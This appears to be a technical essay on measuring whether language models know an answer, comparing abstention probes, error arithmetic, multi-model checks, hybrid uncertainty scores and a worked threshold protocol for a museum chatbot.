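The probabilities behind wrong answers can also show signs of the right one, but these signs are easy to overstate. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the first token of wrong answers from nine chat models. In 16–47% of these answers, at least a fifth of the probability was on tokens that could begin the right answer. In most of these cases the model chose such a token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had the economist's name available. The model put that much probability on suitable tokens but chose a different first token in only 3–10% of all wrong answers.

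### What this means for the two kinds of probe

The difference between recognition and production can explain why studies that use different question formats reach different conclusions about the same model. Zhao and colleagues' six probes must disagree for another reason, because all six evaluate an answer to the same multiple-choice question.

When a multiple-choice probe correctly accepts an answer, the model may be able to recognise that answer but not produce it. Training can directly cause this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts. The models could judge whether an answer was right before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to judge answers better than the ability to produce them when trained on other material. When the training text replaced an old answer with a new one, the models produced the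 new answer but confirmed both as correct. A model whose training had updated the Port Ellery date from 1894 to 1901 might therefore still confirm 1894 if someone suggested it.

Open-ended probes have the opposite weakness, because they can indicate a gap when the model knows the answer but phrases it badly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained a model on medical multiple-choice questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its accuracy without options fell from 63% to 44%, while its accuracy on the same facts with options hardly changed. Of the 300 new errors they examined, 77% were answers that were too long or in the wrong format for the strict marking rule. Adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected 90% of the 300. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge therefore came from how the model wrote its answers and how the test marked them.

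Answer options do not always make a question easier. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked five models the same questions about audio recordings with and without options. Setting aside partly correct answers, 19% of all cases were right only with options and 6% were right only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when it was listed as an option.

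The best question format depends on how the result will be used. A chatbot has to produce its answers, so a multiple-choice probe will probably overestimate how many questions it can answer. A system that chooses between documents or candidate answers mainly needs to recognise the right one, so an open-ended probe could reject questions the system would handle well. Someone deciding whether a model needs more training data should try giving it answer options, hints and room to reason before concluding from a failed open-ended question that it lacks the knowledge.

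## What one verdict can support, and whether combining probes helps

In measurement, *reliability* means getting consistent results on repetition, and *validity* means that the results reflect what they are supposed to measure. A probe that accepted every answer would be perfectly reliable, since no typo or shuffled option could change its verdict, but it would have no validity because it would never find a knowledge gap.

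A probe that accepted every answer could still look respectable, because its share of correct verdicts would equal the share of questions the model gets right. Likewise, a probe that rejected every answer would do well on a weak model. When Zhao and colleagues ran AskCal on Mistral-7B and HellaSwag, the model got 63.1% of the answers wrong. AskCal's verdicts were correct 63.1% of the time, the same as if it had rejected everything. It accepted only six answers, and three of those were wrong.

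### How much error a disagreement proves

Suppose two probes judge the same answers, and one answer key decides whether each verdict is correct. As there are only two possible verdicts, the probes disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Let $b$ be the share of questions on which only probe 1 is wrong, $c$ the share on which only probe 2 is wrong, and $d$ the share on which both are. The error rates are then $e_1 = b + d$ and $e_2 = c + d$, and the probes disagree on a share $D = b + c$. Adding the error rates gives

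$$e_1 + e_2 = D + 2d$$

Since $d$ cannot be negative, the average error of the two probes is at least half their disagreement.

AskCal and NOTA disagreed on 93% of the HellaSwag questions for Mistral, so their average error rate had to be at least 46.5%. Their actual error rates were 36.9% and 60.0%, which add up to 96.9%. Subtracting the 93% and halving the remainder gives the share of questions on which both were wrong, about 2%. This estimate is approximate because NOTA's extra option can change the model's answer. Mistral answered about 63% of the questions incorrectly under each probe, but it may not have missed the same questions each time.

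AskCal and Embedding had the highest agreement in the same test, disagreeing on only 19 of the 1,000 questions. Their error rates were 0.369 and 0.380, so they shared about 365 errors, far more than the pair with the lowest agreement shared.

The identity also applies to one probe run with two prompts, provided the correct verdicts are the same for both. On Mistral and MMLU, a typo in the prompt reversed 20% of SelfRef's verdicts, so its error rate must average at least 10% across the two prompts. The actual error rate was about 50%. Even a probe that gives the same verdicts under both prompts could have any error rate.

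### From disagreement to distrust

The case for distrusting probes because they disagree can be set out in six steps:

1. All the probes try to detect the same thing, which is whether the model knows the answer.
2. Whether the model knows the answer does not depend on which probe someone uses.
3. Probes often give opposite verdicts on the same question.
4. Whenever two probes disagree, at least one is therefore wrong.
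5. The verdicts alone do not show which one.
6. No probe's verdict therefore deserves trust.

Zhao and colleagues argue that different methods applied to the same model should give consistent results, and that abstention systems built on inconsistent probes are "inherently unreliable".

Opposite verdicts are well documented, though differences in rejection rates explain most of them. But disagreement between two probes does not show that both are unreliable. If one probe is right 95% of the time and another's verdicts are coin flips, they will disagree on half the questions. Checking both against an answer key would quickly show which to keep. The key could not settle a new question, but it would show how often each probe is right on questions of that kind.

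The most doubtful premise is that all the probes have the same target. When a model has stored the Port Ellery date but picks the wrong one, a probe that predicts whether the output is correct should reject, and a probe that detects stored information should accept. Both verdicts are right, and the error identity does not apply because there are two answer keys. If the two keys differ on a share $L$ of the questions, then

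$$D \leq e_1 + e_2 + L$$

Two perfect probes would disagree on exactly $L$.

This limits how much disagreement a difference in targets can explain. For example, a detector of guessing should flag lucky guesses, while a detector of wrong answers should not. Mistral got about 37% of the HellaSwag questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it knew about 16% and guessed another 21% correctly, so $L$ would be 0.21. With a disagreement of 0.93, the two detectors' error rates would still have to add up to at least 0.72.

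Different targets can't explain the disagreement between some pairs of probes. TokProb and AskCal, for example, both learn from an answer key, so they share a target by design. They disagreed on 46% of the HellaSwag questions for Mistral, so their error rates must average at least 23%. The actual average was about 40%.

There is a stronger case that MoreInfo measures something different, since a model may ask for more information because a question is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for a search or for passing the question to someone else. A plain rejection does not show which of these would help.

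The argument is a good reason not to treat these six probes as interchangeable. It does not show that every probe is bad, and it is a weak objection to two probes whose stated purposes differ.

### Why agreement is not proof

If disagreement proves error, it is tempting to treat agreement as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and each of two probes gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. An answer that one probe accepts has an 80% chance of being right. If the probes' errors are independent, an answer that both accept has a chance of

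$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.94$$

If the probes always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 80%, and running the second probe was a waste of time.

The same applies to a majority vote. If three probes are each wrong on 30% of the questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 21.6%. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 30%. If exactly two are wrong whenever any probe is wrong, the majority is wrong on 45%, which is worse than any single probe. Zhao and colleagues do not report how a vote among their six probes would have performed.

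Probes of the same model are unlikely to err independently, because a false date that the model has learned can cause all of them to err. Using several models helps only if they have not learned the same falsehood. Lin and colleagues warn that models may share training histories, so their agreement can reflect a common error.

### Asking other models

Feng and colleagues designed two probes that use several models, partly because they doubted that a model could judge its own answers. Neither probe needs a held-out set of labelled questions.

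In COOPERATE, a model proposes an answer, three reviewers comment on it, and a judge model reads the comments and marks the answer true or false. The reviewers can be other models. They can also be the model that proposed the answer, which first writes a passage of factual, commonsense or mathematical knowledge about the question and then reviews the answer with that passage in the prompt. On MMLU, the judge followed the majority of the reviewers 84.2% of the time.

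COMPETE tests whether a model changes its answer after reading passages about the alternatives. If the model picks 1901 for the lighthouse, other models write a passage about each of the other three dates. The original model then answers the question three more times, each time with one of the passages in the prompt and a note that it may ignore irrelevant or wrong information. If it abandons 1901 at least twice, the probe rejects. This assumes that a model changes its answer because it is unsure, but a model could also abandon an answer it knows or keep a false one.

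The tests covered Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four datasets, for 12 settings in all. One of the new methods beat all 11 older ones in nine settings on accuracy among accepted answers, which a probe can raise by accepting fewer answers. Feng and colleagues also report gains of up to 19.3% over the strongest older method, but on a different measure, the share of verdicts that were correct.

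The difference matters a lot for ChatGPT on MMLU. The published rates imply roughly these counts per 1,000 questions:

| Probe | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 595 | 174 | 111 | 120 |
| COOPERATE, same model as reviewers | 538 | 102 | 172 | 188 |
| COMPETE | 324 | 18 | 380 | 278 |

COMPETE accepted only 18 wrong answers, and 94.7% of the answers it accepted were right. But it rejected more than half of the right answers, so only 60.2% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 71.5% for token probability. A stricter threshold would probably have made token probability more accurate on accepted answers too, and the published results do not compare the methods at equal rejection rates. On a set of multi-step knowledge questions, COMPETE counts as a winner with ChatGPT even though it accepted only about 5%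 of the answers.

The new methods also need more model calls per question than SelfRef and NOTA, which take two each. COOPERATE takes eight when one model is used for every role, and COMPETE takes seven, counting the original answer, three passages and three further attempts.

The consistency of COMPETE and COOPERATE is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues reworded the prompts in three ways and describe the methods as relatively robust. With Mistral on MMLU, the share of correct verdicts fell from 64.0% to between 57.7% and 62.3% for COMPETE, and from 56.4% to between 49.8% and 54.4% for COOPERATE. Like F1, this share can stay nearly the same even when individual verdicts reverse.

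Later results for discussion among models are less encouraging. Wang and Zhang tested two methods. In one, five agents with assigned roles propose answers and five others deliberate over them. The other builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer. Both did relatively poorly on open questions. The arguments in the tree were sometimes about side issues. In the deliberation method, the majority could sway a correct minority towards a wrong answer, so discussion can create the shared errors that a second opinion is supposed to catch.

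### Hybrid scores

A cheaper way to combine signals is to merge them into one score before applying a threshold. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a hybrid called CoCoA, which multiplies the improbability of an answer $y$ by its average difference in meaning from $M$ sampled answers:

$$U(y) = -\log P(y) \times \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 0.2 and an average difference of 0.5 has an uncertainty of $1.61 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. If every sample means the same as the answer, the uncertainty is zero, however improbable the answer was. This is useful when the model has phrased a right answer in an unusual way. But a wrong answer that the model always repeats also gets the highest possible confidence, whatever its token probabilities.

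The table compares the hybrid with token confidence alone, using a 3B Llama model.

| Questions | AUROC, token confidence | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, token confidence | ECE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| Answer in a passage | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Trivia | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| School maths | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most reliable method overall. It has the lower calibration error on three of the four sets, but its average AUROC is 0.790, slightly below the 0.797 of token confidence, and it needs ten extra samples per question. A probe with a fitted threshold depends only on ranking, so these results give little reason to draw the extra samples for it.

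They also tried accepting only answers with a hybrid confidence above 0.8. On trivia, accuracy rose from 61% to 87%, and the rule kept 53% of the answers. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 79% to 91%, but the rule discarded about 246 of the 395 right answers. There is no matching test with token confidence, so the gain may come from accepting only high-confidence answers rather than from combining signals.

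For high-risk uses, they suggest, but did not test, taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead of their product. A low uncertainty could then no longer offset a high one, though the system would accept fewer answers.

Other hybrids use stated confidence. Wang and Zhang found that two of them, SteerConf and DiNCo, did especially well on open questions. DiNCo also has the model rate its confidence in rival answers. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 in the date 1901 and 0.6 in each of 1894 and 1907. Only one date can be right, so DiNCo divides 0.8 by the total of 2.0 to get 0.4. It then averages this with the share of sampled answers that agree on 1901. If that share is 60%, the final score is 0.5. This combination corrects for a model's tendency to state high confidence in everything. Correcting a specific fault seems a better reason to combine signals than the hope that their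 errors will cancel out.

Even so, SteerConf barely outperformed stated confidence averaged over five samples. Much of the benefit of combining signals may therefore come from asking the model more than once.

### Many steps, one outcome

Dependence is also a problem when a model works as an *agent*, taking a series of actions such as searches before it answers. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the model's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds, even if the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and both must succeed. The product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds only when the other fails.

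They also tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B that searched for information to answer 300 questions. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.591 and a calibration error of 0.125. A baseline using only the number of steps taken so far had an AUROC of 0.562 and a calibration error of 0.046. The baseline had the advantage of learning from past outcomes, but the agent's estimates were still only slightly better than the step count at distinguishing successes from failures. Recalibrating the agent's estimates reduced their calibration error to 0.028 but left their AUROC almost unchanged at 0.588.

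The average also hid changes during the task. The agent was overconfident in the first quarter, underconfident in the middle and overconfident again in the last quarter. A threshold fitted on all steps together could therefore be too lenient near the end, when the agent is about to answer. Most of these runs had only three steps, and the model dates from 2024, so newer agents may behave differently.

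### A worked protocol

The right probe depends on what happens after each verdict. Suppose a museum runs a chatbot that answers visitors' questions about dates in local history. The chatbot shows an answer if the probe accepts it and searches the museum's archive otherwise. The figures below are invented.

To define a correct verdict, the museum adopts the usage reading, because it wants to know whether the date on the screen is right. The test questions should not include answer options, because visitors do not get any and a model may recognise a date that it cannot produce.

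The museum decides that showing a wrong date is ten times as bad as running a search. This example assumes that a search always finds the right date. The museum collects 1,000 real questions, marks the chatbot's answers by hand and tries token confidence first because it takes little compute.

| Rule | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Searches | Incorrect verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
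| Accept everything | 700 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Accept at 0.5 or above | 640 | 130 | 230 | 190 | 1,530 |
| Accept at 0.9 or above | 420 | 25 | 555 | 305 | 805 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

Feng and colleagues' rule would set the threshold at 0.5, because that makes the fewest mistakes. The museum should choose 0.9, which gives more incorrect verdicts but costs about half as much. The table includes the two constant rules because a probe that cannot beat both is not worth using. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe fails this test, since searching for every answer would be cheaper.

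To test the threshold on new questions, the museum fixes it at 0.9 and marks another 1,000 answers, using the chatbot's exact prompt. If the counts are the same as before, 420 of the 445 answers the probe accepts are right, which is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96%.

**To check that verdicts repeat,** the museum runs the same prompts again unchanged, then with a typo added to each question. Suppose 10 verdicts change on the plain rerun and 70 change after the typos. In 45 of those 70 cases, the chatbot also gives a different date, so a different verdict may be correct. In the other 25, the verdict changes but the date doesn't, so these cases are a better measure of the probe's own instability.

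**A second probe is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs.** Suppose the museum samples more answers to the 445 questions that the probe accepted and rejects those on which the samples disagree. If this catches 10 of the 25 wrong answers and also rejects 40 right ones, the cost of wrong answers falls by the equivalent of 100 searches, and the museum runs 50 more searches. The net saving is 50 searches, or about 0.11 of a search per question. The second probe is worthwhile only if sampling the extra answers costs less than that, regardless of how often the two probes agree.

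The museum should publish all four counts (accepted and rejected answers, each split into right and wrong), along with the model, prompt, threshold, marking rule and number of reversed verdicts. An accepted date has about a 94% chance of being right. For a rejected date the chance is about 50%, since 280 of the 555 rejected answers were right. A rejection is therefore worth following up in the archive, but it is weak evidence that the model does not know the date. The museum will need to measure these figures again if it changes the model or the prompt, or if visitors start asking about people instead of dates.
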